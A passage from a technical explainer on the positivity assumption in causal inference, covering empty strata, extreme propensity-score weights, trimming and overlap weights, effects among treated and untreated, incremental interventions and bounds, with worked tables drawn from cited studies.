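| 8 | 256 | 20 | almost none | 12% |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 | 6% | 59% |

All these gaps are due to chance, because everyone in the example has the same probability of treatment. Real samples have more gaps, because people are not spread evenly over strata. If the 5,120 people fall into the 1,024 strata at random, some strata will have only one or two members, and the 6% in the last row rises to about 15%.

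The problem is most severe with a continuous covariate. If a hospital records age to the day, hardly any two patients share a stratum, so almost every stratum has no patients on one of the treatments. Zivich and colleagues point out that a larger sample does not solve this. The analyst has to group ages into bands or fit a model, and both require an assumption about how similar patients of slightly different ages are.

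### Many covariates in an unlimited sample

In the last table, more records would eventually fill every gap because treatment did not depend on the covariates. Researchers add covariates to make exchangeability more plausible, but when treatment does depend on them, adding more can also push propensity scores towards 0 and 1 in the population itself.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how severe the conflict is. They studied a stronger version of positivity called strict overlap, which requires

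η ≤ e(L) ≤ 1 − η

for everyone, where η is a fixed number above zero. With η = 0.1, every propensity score must lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

In an invented example, half of a population is treated, and researchers record many unrelated yes-or-no traits. Each trait is only slightly more common among treated people (55%) than untreated people (45%). By Bayes' rule, each trait a person has multiplies their odds of having been treated by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each trait they lack divides the odds by the same amount. With ten traits, a person who has all of them has odds of 1.22^10, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a propensity score of 0.88, so all scores lie between 0.12 and 0.88. With 100 traits, about 48% of people have scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and with 1,000 traits more than 99% do.

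D'Amour and colleagues proved a general limit on such differences. Suppose that half the population is treated and that there are k uncorrelated covariates, each with standard deviation s. Strict overlap then requires the average difference between the treated and untreated means to be no more than

s × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) ÷ √k.

With η = 0.1 and s about 0.5, as in the example, the limit is 42 percentage points with ten traits, 13 with 100 and 4 with 1,000. A difference of 10 points on each of 1,000 unrelated traits is therefore incompatible with strict overlap. Collecting more records does not change the limit, because the formula does not depend on the number of records.

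The proof starts from the fact that strict overlap limits how much more common any combination of covariates can be in one group than in the other. With η = 0.1 and half the population treated, no combination can be more than nine times as common. If the covariates are unrelated to each other, the more one differs between the groups, the less the others can. For the same reason, no method can guess people's treatment from their covariates correctly more than 90% of the time. So if a model predicts the treatment of new patients with 95% accuracy, some propensity scores must be below 0.1 or above 0.9.

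*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls positivity a strong requirement for observational studies with many covariates. It is easier to meet if the covariates measure much the same thing, like 100 blood tests for the same illness, because the later tests add little information about who was treated. It is also easier if treatment depends on only a few of the covariates. D'Amour and colleagues caution that assuming this also restricts what the confounders can be, in ways that may be implausible.

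### Near-empty strata and extreme weights

An untreated person with a propensity score of 0.99 gets a weight of 100. Suppose each of 100 critical patients has a 1% chance of not receiving a heart transplant. In 37% of samples, all of them receive one, and the weighted count of untreated patients leaves this group out. In another 37%, one patient goes without and counts as 100 people, so the estimated risk without a transplant for the whole stratum is either 0% or 100%. In the remaining 26%, two or more patients go without, and the 100 patients count as 200 or more. The weighted count is correct on average over many samples, but it can be far off in the one sample a researcher has.

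Under some conditions, the variance becomes infinite. The variance formula for the stratified estimate contains the term σ₀²(L)/(1 − e(L)), averaged over the population. Write u for 1 − e(L), the chance of going untreated, and suppose that σ₀² is the same in every stratum. The question is then whether the average of 1/u is finite. If u has density c × u^(c−1) between 0 and 1, the average is

E[1/u] = ∫ c × u^(c−2) du = c/(c − 1) if c is greater than 1,

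and it is infinite if c is 1 or less. When c = 1, all values of u are equally common. Everyone has some chance of going untreated, so the average effect is identified, and yet the variance is infinite. When c = 2, people with a very small u are rarer and the average is only 2. What matters is how many people have a chance close to zero, as well as how close it gets.

Strict overlap prevents the problem because it keeps 1/u from exceeding 1/η. D'Amour and colleagues credit the economists Shakeeb Khan and Elie Tamer with showing in 2010 that, without strict overlap or some assumption about the outcomes, no standard estimator is guaranteed to have an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size in every population.

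Extreme weights are common in practice. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) cites reports of them in studies of methotrexate for arthritis, HIV drugs, warfarin and metformin. Analysts often truncate them, replacing any weight beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile.

Spreafico tested this on simulated patients with HIV. In one scenario with 500 patients, 90% always started treatment if a check-up found a CD4 count (a measure of immune function) below 400, while the other 10% started or didn't at random. The true immediate effect of treatment was −1.5 on the log-odds scale, a 78% reduction in the odds of death in each period. The table shows the results over 1,000 simulated datasets. The last column, the root mean squared error, combines bias and random variation.

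| Weights | Average estimate (truth: −1.5) | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Not truncated | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Truncated at 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Truncated at 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Mild truncation made the estimates more accurate. Stronger truncation made them less variable but wrong, because it removed most of the apparent benefit. Truncation reduces the influence of the few untreated patients with low CD4 counts, who are the only evidence of what happens to such patients without the drug. In the most severe scenarios, patients who were never treated appeared to survive longer than those who were always treated.

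Larger samples did not remove these errors, and rare treatment may not be the only reason. Spreafico describes the model for the weights as correctly specified, but it assumes that the chance of treatment changes smoothly with the CD4 count, whereas in the simulation the chance jumps at 400. That mismatch probably causes some of the bias.

Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods*, varied overlap directly in simulations. They measured it as the area shared by the propensity score distributions of treated and untreated people, which is 100% if the two are identical. Half the people in the simulations were treated, so at 50% overlap, someone who knew a person's propensity score could guess their treatment correctly 75% of the time.

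The study compared four methods: matching, weighting, outcome modelling, and a combination of the last two. Its 45 scenarios had between 100 and 1,000 patients and between 20% and 80% overlap. With high overlap, the methods generally estimated the average effect well. With overlap of 50% or less, all four performed poorly. Bias rose quickly, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect much less than 95% of the time. The software still returned a risk difference in every scenario, so an analyst would have seen no error message.

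### Why identification is not enough

Even strict overlap does not guarantee a good estimate. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) argues that a study can meet every condition for identification and still give researchers no reliable way to estimate the effect. The paper builds on a 1997 result by Robins and Ritov.

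One of their simulations shows why. Let L be a continuous covariate, such as a severity score between 0 and 1, and suppose there are 1,000 patients. Divide the range of L into 100,000 narrow bins of two alternating types. In one type, patients have a 10% chance of treatment and a 10% risk of death. In the other, both figures are 90%. The treatment has no effect on anyone. (Death stands in here for the unnamed outcome of the simulation.)

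The average effect is identified, because every propensity score is either 0.1 or 0.9 and L is the only confounder. But 82% of the treated patients die, compared with 18% of the untreated, and sorting the patients into ten or even 100 strata leaves this difference unchanged, because each stratum contains equal numbers of bins with each propensity score. Using the bins as strata would remove the confounding, but only about five pairs of patients share a bin, and only about one of those pairs includes both a treated and an untreated patient.

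Several million records would be enough for this population but too few for another with narrower bins, and for any larger sample there is a population with bins that are narrower still. Aronow and colleagues therefore say that no estimator is uniformly consistent without further assumptions, which means that no sample size guarantees a given accuracy in every population that satisfies consistency, exchangeability and strict overlap.

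An experimenter who had set the treatment probabilities would not have this problem. Weighting patients using the known probabilities gives a 50% risk of death for both groups, on average, however narrow the bins are. In some of the simulations, estimators using the true scores had lower errors than those using estimated scores. Aronow and colleagues conclude that randomised trials have an advantage even over observational studies that measure every confounder. They direct the argument at Judea Pearl, who had written that there was no need to put such trials on a pedestal.

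The alternating bins are a worst case. In ordinary medicine, a patient with a severity score of 0.500 probably has nearly the same prospects as one with a score of 0.501, and an analyst who assumes this can estimate the effect. Aronow and colleagues accept that such assumptions help, but point out that analysts cannot verify them from the data. They consider abrupt changes more likely when software such as a recommender system assigns the treatments, and they advise recording the probabilities it used.

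### How to find the gaps

The simplest check is to count treated and untreated people in every stratum. Messer, Oakes and Mason (2010) did this in *Effects of Socioeconomic and Racial Residential Segregation on Preterm Birth*, a study of 31,715 births in two North Carolina counties. They wanted to separate the effect of living in a deprived neighbourhood from the effect of living in a segregated one. Westreich and Cole wrote their commentary in response to this study. The table shows how the 105 census tracts of Wake County, which served as neighbourhoods, were distributed.

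| Share of Black residents | Least deprived quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most deprived quarter |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Lowest quarter | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Third quarter | 1 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Highest quarter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

To isolate the effect of deprivation, the researchers had to compare more and less deprived tracts with a similar share of Black residents. Among the tracts with the lowest share, none was in the two most deprived quarters. The data cover every tract in the county, so these gaps exist in the population itself, and records of more births would not fill them.

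Messer and colleagues also fitted a regression, which gave estimates even for combinations that no tract had. They measured precision by dividing the upper limit of each 95% confidence interval by the lower one. For Black women, this ratio was 3.6 for the least deprived tracts with the highest share of Black residents, although there were no such tracts, and 2.8 for the most deprived tracts with the highest share, of which there were 20. For white women, it was 1.6 in both cases. The confidence intervals therefore gave little or no indication that some estimates rested on no data.

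Checking one covariate at a time can miss an empty stratum. In the table of 246 people, those with V = 0 include 90 treated and 25 untreated, and those with W = 0 include 53 treated and 26 untreated. Only the combination V = 0 and W = 0 has no untreated people.

A table with 1,024 rows is hard to check by hand, but a computer can search for the combinations using a decision tree. The tree splits the records by whichever covariate best separates treated from untreated people, then splits each part again in the same way. The analyst looks for final groups in which almost everyone had the same treatment. Each group has a readable description, such as "critical condition and over 80", so the analyst can ask a doctor whether a rule explains it. The groups should not be too small, because a tree that can isolate five people at a time will find many gaps that are due to chance.

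Scatterplots also work well with a few covariates. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) notes that overlap becomes hard to achieve with a moderate or large number of covariates. It describes a weaker requirement that every treated person lie within the outer boundary of the untreated people's covariates, and vice versa. An estimate for a 70-year-old could then rely on people aged 65 and 75, but not on people who are all under 60. Even this requirement is difficult to satisfy with many covariates.

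A plot of propensity scores reduces all the covariates to one dimension. The analyst plots the distribution of scores for treated and untreated people and looks for regions where only one group appears. For the 246 people, Zivich and colleagues' logistic regression would give 15 treated people a score of about 0.94, with no untreated people near that score. But a plot can only reveal gaps that depend on covariates in the model. Lefort and colleagues found a skewed distribution of scores among patients who had started natalizumab before fingolimod was available. These patients had no chance of getting fingolimod, but the plot could not show this because the model left out the starting date.

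None of these checks measures how much a gap distorts the estimate. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, propose the parametric bootstrap for this purpose. The analyst fits one model for treatment and another for the outcome, then pretends both are true, so that the true effect is known. They then use the models to simulate many datasets, apply the planned estimator to each and compare the average estimate with the known effect.

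If the models give each of the 15 people in the stratum a 6% chance of going untreated and a 50% risk of the outcome without treatment, all 15 are treated in 40% of simulated datasets. Unnormalised weighting then counts no untreated outcomes for this stratum, so on average it underestimates E[Y^0] by 1.2 percentage points. Petersen and colleagues warn that sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance. That can happen here because no one in the stratum gets an extreme weight when all 15 are treated, so the estimate looks stable.

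The bootstrap depends on the fitted models. If doctors follow a rule of treating everyone in the stratum, the 6% is an artefact of the regression, and the bootstrap estimate of bias will be small even though the effect is not identified.

### Which covariates need positivity?

An empty stratum doesn't matter if exchangeability holds without adjusting for the covariate that creates it, as with eye colour. Labrecque and colleagues simulated a treatment that men cannot receive and 69% of women do. The treatment multiplies the risk of the outcome by 1.30, and a confounder, C, multiplies both the chance of treatment and the risk of the outcome by 1.75. In one version, being male also lowers the risk of the outcome by a quarter. In the other, sex affects only treatment, which makes it an instrumental variable. The table shows the estimated risk ratios.

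| Adjusted for | Sex affects treatment and outcome | Sex affects treatment only |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Nothing | 1.81 | 1.45 |
| Sex | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| C and sex | 1.30 | 1.30 |

If sex affects both treatment and outcome, the analyst must adjust for it, and the men then provide no information about the effect of treatment. If sex affects only treatment, the men are useful as additional untreated people. Adjusting for sex then makes the estimate less precise, even when C is recorded. When C is not recorded, adjusting for sex also increases the bias, as with the HLA genes, and raises the estimate from 1.45 to 1.67.

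Removing the men increases the bias because their lack of treatment did not depend on C. If half the population has C, then 64% of treated women have it but only 20% of untreated women do. This assumption reproduces the published ratios. Half of the men also have C, so including them raises the share among all untreated people to 43%, which is closer to the share among the treated.

Researchers sometimes exploit this by adding patients from before a new drug existed to the control group of a small trial. Labrecque and colleagues point out that no doctor could have chosen who went without the drug in those years, so such choices cannot cause confounding among the added patients. The comparison can still be biased if those patients differ from the trial's patients in other ways, for example because general care has improved.

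Leaving out a covariate that affects only treatment also reduces the number of strata. In the study of 5,120 people with a tenth treated, going from ten covariates to nine reduces the share of strata that lack treated or untreated people from 59% to 35%. Hahn and Herren (2022), in *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects*, examine when a smaller set of covariates, or a simpler summary of them, still satisfies exchangeability and gives a more precise estimate. Churilov and colleagues advise researchers to exclude known instrumental variables, but note that dropping a real confounder to fill empty strata replaces one bias with another.

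It is hard to know whether a covariate affects the outcome. Labrecque and colleagues explain that comparing the risks of untreated men and untreated women shows whether sex is safe to ignore only if there is no other confounding. In their second simulation, sex has no effect on the outcome, but C is more common among untreated men than among untreated women. If C is not recorded, the untreated men appear to have about a 20% higher risk, and an analyst who trusted this comparison would adjust for sex and make the estimate worse.

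## Which narrower effects can still be estimated?

If the covariate that creates an empty stratum affects the outcome, leaving it out of the analysis brings confounding back. The analyst can instead keep the covariate and estimate a narrower effect, either for fewer people or for a less drastic change in treatment.

We can illustrate these questions by adding the outcomes to the 246-person table. Zivich and colleagues don't name the outcome, so suppose it is death.

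| Stratum | Propensity score | Died, treated | Died, untreated | Difference (points) |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| V = 1, W = 1 | 0.25 | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 18 of 50 (36.0%) | +5.2 |
| V = 1, W = 0 | 0.59 | 9 of 38 (23.7%) | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | −18.6 |
| V = 0, W = 1 | 0.75 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) | −24.0 |
| V = 0, W = 0 | 1 | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | nobody | unknown |

### Dropping the empty stratum

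The simplest remedy is restriction, which Rubin suggested in 1977 for a single covariate with a few values. The analyst discards every stratum that lacks treated or untreated people and standardises over the rest:

effect = Σ n × (difference in the stratum) ÷ Σ n,

where n is the number of people in a stratum and the sums run only over the strata that remain. For the table, this gives

(67 × 5.2 − 64 × 18.6 − 100 × 24.0) ÷ 231 = −14.0 points,

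or −0.140. It is the average effect for the 231 people who have V = 1 or W = 1 or both, provided that exchangeability holds in their strata. The estimate says nothing about the other 15.

Restriction works best when the people left out are easy to describe. If V = 0 and W = 0 meant "over 80 and in critical condition", a doctor could see at once which patients the result covers.

### Trimming by propensity score

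With dozens of covariates there are too many strata to inspect, so analysts often discard people whose estimated propensity score is close to 0 or 1. In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) worked out which cutoff gives the most precise estimate, and found that keeping people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is close to the best choice for a wide range of score distributions.

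Their reasoning assumes that outcomes are equally variable in every stratum, with or without treatment. Call this variance σ². In a stratum of n people with score e, the difference between the two group means has variance

σ²/(n × e) + σ²/(n × (1 − e)) = (σ²/n) × k, where k = 1/(e × (1 − e)).

The number k measures how hard it is to learn about people with that score. It is 4 when e is 0.5, 11 when e is 0.1 or 0.9, and 101 when e is 0.01 or 0.99. If the analyst keeps N people whose average k is K, the estimated average effect has variance σ² × K/N, or

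σ² × (sum of everyone's k) ÷ N².

Adding one more person raises the sum by a fraction k/(N × K) and raises N² by a fraction of about 2/N. The variance therefore falls if k is less than 2K and rises if k is more. So the analyst should keep people whose k is below twice the average of those kept, and the best cutoff α solves

1/(α × (1 − α)) = 2K.

Since k is never below 4, 2K is at least 8, and the best cutoff can't exceed 0.146. If all scores between 0 and 1 are equally common, the best cutoff is 0.102. *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), the longer working paper behind the article, tested flat, humped and U-shaped distributions of scores. In these tests, the variance with a cutoff of 0.1 was never more than 4% above the lowest that trimming could achieve.

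The rule doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an analyst can't use it to pick a sample that gives the answer they want. It also doesn't depend on whether the people who remain are a group anyone wants to study.

Trimming the table at 0.1 removes only the 15 people with a score of 1 and gives −0.140 again. The logistic regression without a product term gives those 15 people a score of about 0.94 instead. A cutoff of 0.1 still removes them, but a cutoff of 0.05 would keep them, even though no untreated people resemble them.

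Crump and colleagues also applied their method to LaLonde's job-training data, with 185 trainees and 2,490 men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. The best cutoff was 0.066, which left 129 trainees and 183 survey men. They calculated that trimming made the variance 160,000 times smaller, because most of the survey men differed greatly from the trainees. But it also removed 56 trainees, so the result no longer described all the trainees.

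Results can depend heavily on the propensity score cutoff. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, compared health spending by white and Hispanic Americans in 2009, weighting the two groups to match on 31 covariates. The comparison is descriptive, since nobody assigns ethnicity. White people spent $699 more when the analysis included everybody. The gap was $611 after they discarded people with scores outside 0.01 to 0.99, $1,326 with a cutoff of 0.05 and $1,171 with a cutoff of 0.1. The figures can differ because each describes a different set of people, but a reader who saw only one would not know how much the cutoff mattered.

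Trimming is easy to confuse with truncation, which caps extreme weights but discards nobody. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that trimming changes the population, while truncation is still meant to estimate the effect in the whole population, with some bias. Truncation can't fix an empty control stratum because there are no untreated records in it whose weights could be capped.

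### Overlap weights

Li and colleagues propose a method that needs no cutoff. Overlap weights count each treated record as 1 − e and each untreated record as e, which is the probability of the treatment that the person did not receive. A stratum of n people has n × e treated members and n × (1 − e) untreated ones, so each side has a total weight of n × e × (1 − e). The estimate is

effect = Σ n × e × (1 − e) × (difference in the stratum) ÷ Σ n × e × (1 − e).

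In the table, the three usable strata have weights of 12.7, 15.4 and 18.8, and the estimate is −0.143. The 15 people in the stratum with no controls each have a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so they drop out of the estimate.

A linear regression with an indicator for every stratum implicitly applies these same weights. Li and colleagues choose them deliberately, partly because they make the estimate more precise when outcomes are equally variable everywhere. The factor e × (1 − e) cancels the small denominators that can make the variance of inverse probability weighting infinite.

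In their comparison of white and Asian Americans, one Asian woman had a body mass index of 55.4, the highest among the 1,446 Asian respondents, and a propensity score (here the estimated probability of being white) close to 1. Inverse probability weighting gave her almost a third of the Asian respondents' total weight. With overlap weights, no respondent's share reached 0.1%.

When the scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights also give the two groups exactly the same mean for every covariate in the model. They don't guarantee balance on combinations of covariates that the model omits. Liu and colleagues note that estimated scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so people with no counterparts tend to receive a small weight instead of none. With the logistic scores for the table, each of the 15 people without counterparts gets a weight of 0.06, and the estimate moves to −0.138. The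 weighted groups have the same means for V and W, but only the treated group contains people with V = 0 and W = 0.

### Effects among the treated and among the untreated

An empty control stratum doesn't affect every average equally. Consider first the effect among the people who went untreated:

E[Y^1 − Y^0 | A = 0] = Σ_l E[Y | A = 1, L = l] × Pr(L = l | A = 0) − E[Y | A = 0].

The last term comes from the observed deaths among the untreated. The sum requires treated people only in strata that contain untreated people. A stratum with no untreated people has a share, Pr(L = l | A = 0), of zero, so its missing death rate is not used in the calculation.

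Of the 101 untreated people in the table, 40 died. If they had received the treatment and died at the treated rate in their own stratum, the expected number of deaths would be

50 × 7/17 + 26 × 9/38 + 25 × 15/75 = 31.7.

The effect among the untreated is therefore (31.7 − 40)/101, or −0.082.

The effect among the treated swaps the roles:

The average effect in the treated can still be estimated when some strata contain no treated people, provided that every stratum with treated people also contains untreated people. If consistency holds and Y^0 is independent of A given L, this effect is E[Y^1 − Y^0 | A = 1] = E[Y | A = 1] − Σ_l E[Y | A = 0, L = l] × Pr(L = l | A = 1). The sum averages the untreated people's mean outcomes across strata, weighting each stratum by the proportion of all treated people who are in it.

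To estimate the average effect on the treated, the analyst needs an untreated death rate for every stratum that contains treated people. One of these strata has 15 treated people and no untreated people, so its untreated death rate, x, can't be estimated from the records. Of the 145 treated people, 38 died. Without treatment, the expected number of deaths is 55.2 + 15x, so the effect is (38 − 55.2 − 15x)/145, which can't be calculated without x.

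The same asymmetry appears in the weights. To estimate the effect among the treated, the analyst weights each untreated record by e/(1 − e), which grows without limit as e approaches 1. To estimate the effect among the untreated, the analyst weights each treated record by (1 − e)/e, which grows without limit as e approaches 0. A stratum with only untreated people, where e = 0, therefore prevents estimation of the effect among the untreated but not of the effect among the treated.

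Which effect can still be estimated matters for policy. A hospital that has a stratum with no untreated patients can estimate the effect of extending the treatment to patients who currently go without it, but not the effect of withdrawing it from those who get it. Labrecque's prenatal programme is the opposite case. The data identify its effect in the hospitals that ran it, but a ministry considering extending it needs to know its effect in the hospitals that did not.

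### Why the estimates differ

The methods use the same three differences within strata but weight them differently. The table shows each stratum's share of the total weight.

| Stratum | Difference (points) | Restriction | Overlap weights | Effect among the untreated | Effect among the treated |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| V = 1, W = 1 | +5.2 | 29.0% | 27.1% | 49.5% | 11.7% |
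| V = 1, W = 0 | −18.6 | 27.7% | 32.9% | 25.7% | 26.2% |
| V = 0, W = 1 | −24.0 | 43.3% | 40.0% | 24.8% | 51.7% |
| V = 0, W = 0 | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.3% |
| Average effect | | −0.140 | −0.143 | −0.082 | not identified |

Restriction and overlap weights give nearly the same estimate because the remaining scores run only from 0.25 to 0.75, and e × (1 − e) varies little over that range. The effect among the untreated is smaller because half of them have V = 1 and W = 1, the stratum where treatment appears to be slightly harmful. Treatment seems to have helped more in the strata that doctors treated more often, as one would expect if they had some idea who would benefit.

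Some of this could be due to chance. The +5.2 is based on only 17 treated people and has a standard error of about 14 points, while each of the three averages has a standard error of 7 or 8. But if the differences in the table were the true ones, each of the three averages would be the correct answer to a different question.

### Rules that never demand the impossible

An analyst can also keep the whole population and compare policies less extreme than treating everyone or treating no one. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* states the weaker form of positivity that these policies require. If a policy would ever give treatment a to people with L = l, then people with L = l must have some chance of receiving a in the observed population. Combinations of a and l that the policy never uses can be empty.

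van der Laan and Petersen (2007), in *Causal Effect Models for Realistic Individualized Treatment and Intention to Treat Rules*, define a realistic rule as one that always picks from the options open to a patient. They had in mind patients who must stop a drug because of pregnancy or serious side effects. For the 246 people, such a rule could be to withhold treatment from everyone who might go without it and to treat the rest:

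d(L) = 1 if e(L) = 1, and d(L) = 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, the expected number of deaths is 102.2, including seven among the 15 people who still receive treatment. If everyone received treatment, 69.7 deaths would be expected. The difference is −32.5 deaths among 246 people, or −0.132. This equals the restricted estimate of −0.140 multiplied by 231/246, because the 15 people receive the same treatment under both policies and contribute nothing to the difference. The average now covers everyone, but it adds no information about the treatment's effect on those 15.

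Realistic rules are more useful when a treatment has several levels. In *Estimating the Effect of Vigorous Physical Activity on Mortality in the Elderly*, Bembom and van der Laan (2007) studied 2,051 Californians aged 55 and over and divided vigorous exercise into six levels. Some participants were too ill for the highest levels. Bembom and van der Laan counted a level as realistic for a person if at least 5% of people with the same characteristics chose it. One rule assigned each person the highest realistic level that did not exceed a target. Another, called an intention-to-treat rule, assigned the target where it was realistic and otherwise left people to exercise as they already did.

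Under the realistic and intention-to-treat rules, high levels of exercise reduced five-year mortality by about 15% to 30%, although most of these estimates fell just short of statistical significance. Conventional estimates, which were calculated as if everyone exercised at the target level, showed much larger benefits from strenuous exercise. Bembom and van der Laan attribute the difference to bias, since the only people observed at high levels were healthy enough to reach them.

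### Shifting everyone's odds

A realistic rule still depends on deciding who could have gone without treatment. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, avoids that decision by multiplying everyone's odds of treatment by the same number, δ. A person with score e then has a new probability of treatment

q = δ × e ÷ (δ × e + 1 − e).

With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance becomes 60%, a 25% chance becomes 33% and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. A probability of 0 stays at 0 and a probability of 1 stays at 1, whatever δ is. The mean outcome after the shift is

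Σ_l Pr(L = l) × (q × E[Y | A = 1, L = l] + (1 − q) × E[Y | A = 0, L = l]).

In an empty control stratum, q = 1, so the missing untreated mean has a weight of zero. The formula needs consistency and exchangeability but not positivity. It gives the following results for the 246 people.

| δ | Share treated | Risk of death |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Approaching 0 | 6.1% | 41.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.4% | 33.8% |
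| 1 (no change) | 58.9% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 30.1% |
| Growing without limit | 100% | 28.4% |

The first and last rows are the two policies compared above, treating only the 15 people who always receive treatment and treating everybody.

The method has another advantage when people can start or stop treatment repeatedly. Ten successive yes-or-no treatments can occur in 1,024 different sequences. Kennedy calculates that even if a coin toss decided each treatment, a trial would need nearly 12,000 patients for a 99% chance of seeing every sequence. A curve of the mean outcome against δ summarises such a study however many treatments it includes. In *Incremental causal effects* (2021), Bonvini, McClean and colleagues consider the method especially useful for these studies, because positivity is more likely to fail when there are more occasions for treatment.

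Kennedy concedes that these effects are often "more descriptive" than prescriptive. No hospital can order its doctors to double the odds of treatment for each kind of patient. At best, the shift resembles what happens when doctors become a little more willing to treat, and the effect of that depends on who gets the extra treatments. Doubling the odds in the table adds about 31 treatments and prevents about four deaths. If the same number of extra treatments went first to untreated people with V = 0 and W = 1, they would prevent about seven deaths. If they all went to people with V = 1 and W = 1, they would cause one or two deaths.

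### The dispute over changing the question

Petersen and colleagues describe all such remedies as trading some closeness to the original question for an effect that the data can identify. Critics think researchers make this trade too readily. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) use an adapted song lyric, "I love the parameter I'm near," to mock it in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*.

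One estimator can still address the original question when strata are nearly empty. It drops the records with extreme scores, then uses a curve fitted near the cutoff to estimate what those records would have contributed. In a study of whether expanding Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, changed mortality, this reduced the average width of the confidence band from 68 deaths per 100,000 to 17. But the method assumes that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it can't help with a stratum where a rule allows only one treatment.

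Crump and colleagues, who proposed this trimming method, write that it would be hard to argue that the trimmed population is of interest in itself, and that they "will not attempt to do so". They advise reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the one for the full population. They also mention that trimming can work well for finding out whether a drug harms anyone, since evidence of harm in one well-measured group is enough to establish that it does.

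Li and colleagues defend the change of question more strongly, arguing that the effect of switching an entire population from one treatment to another is often of little use because no doctor would give a drug to patients it is known to harm. Overlap weights emphasise people who had a substantial chance of receiving either treatment. In medicine, these may be the patients whose treatment doctors disagree about, and research on them may be the most needed. In social policy, they may be the people whose treatment would change first in response to new evidence.

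This reply is good when a score near 0.5 reflects real indecision among doctors. But a score of 0.5 can also occur when half the hospitals treat all such patients and the other half treat none, even if no doctor is undecided. The overlap population also depends on local treatment habits. If a new guideline led doctors to treat 95% of people with V = 1 and W = 0 instead of 59%, that stratum would lose most of its weight. The overlap estimate would move from −0.143 to −0.128, even though the treatment worked as before.

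The population defined by overlap weights is also hard to picture. Restriction either includes a person or leaves them out, whereas overlap weights count someone with a propensity score of 0.59 as 0.24 of a person and someone with a score of 0.25 as 0.19. A researcher can publish the weighted group's average age and severity, but a doctor still can't tell whether a particular patient belongs to it. An analyst can use the decision trees that look for gaps to replace a cutoff on the score with a readable rule, such as "under 80 and not in critical condition".

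Researchers could also choose the question that gives the answer they want, since the estimates for the 246 people range from −0.082 to −0.143. Liu and colleagues recommend using the purpose of the study to decide in advance whether the target is the whole population, the treated or the untreated. The analyst should then narrow the target only as far as the gaps in the data require.

Estimating a narrower effect is hardest to justify when the rule that emptied the stratum is in question. Doctors might give every critical patient a heart transplant because they correctly believe it helps, or because nobody has tried anything else. A hospital deciding whether to continue this practice can't use an estimate that excludes those patients or assumes they will keep receiving transplants.

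## Can the effect in the whole population still be bounded or extrapolated?

A hospital may want the average effect for all its patients, including those in a stratum with no untreated records. It can either report a range that allows for every possible value of that stratum's death rate without treatment, or add an assumption that gives the rate a value. The range needs fewer assumptions and can still be narrow.

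### Trying every possible death rate

In the table of 246 people, write x for the risk of death that the 15 people with V = 0 and W = 0 would have without treatment. Standardising over all four strata gives

E[Y^1] = 69.7/246 = 0.284
E[Y^0] = (95.2 + 15x)/246 = 0.387 + 0.061x,

so the average effect is −0.103 − 0.061x. A risk can't be below 0 or above 1. Setting x = 0 gives an effect of −0.103, and setting x = 1 gives −0.164. If consistency and exchangeability hold and the death rates in the table are exact, the treatment lowers the average risk of death whatever would have happened to those 15 people.

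The width of the range is the share of the population in the empty stratum, as it was for the altered transplant records. Here that share is 15/246, or 6.1 percentage points. Unnormalised weighting produced both ends of the transplant range, −0.20 when it counted survivors and +0.40 when it counted deaths. When only one treatment is missing, an analyst can therefore get the bounds by running that faulty calculation once for each outcome.

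The range from −0.164 to −0.103 does not include sampling error. In the 246-person table, each end has a standard error of about 0.066, so a 95% interval for the average effect runs from about −0.29 to +0.03. With moderately more records and the same death rates, the interval would exclude zero, but however many records were added, it would not become narrower than the range itself.

The method also requires the outcome to have a minimum and a maximum. If earnings can be anywhere from $0 to $60,000 and 6% of people are in an empty stratum, the bounds on the average effect are $3,600 apart, about twice the $1,794 effect of job training in the experiment. A lower maximum would narrow the bounds, but it is valid only if nobody in the empty stratum could earn more.

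### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski published a more cautious version in 1990 that drops exchangeability as well as positivity. James Robins had derived similar bounds independently in 1989. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, sets out the first step:

E[Y^1] = E[Y^1 | A = 1] × Pr(A = 1) + E[Y^1 | A = 0] × Pr(A = 0).

The records don't show E[Y^1 | A = 0], the risk that the untreated people would have had with treatment, or E[Y^0 | A = 1], the risk that the treated people would have had without it. Manski's bounds are calculated by replacing each of these risks with its lowest and highest possible values, 0 and 1.

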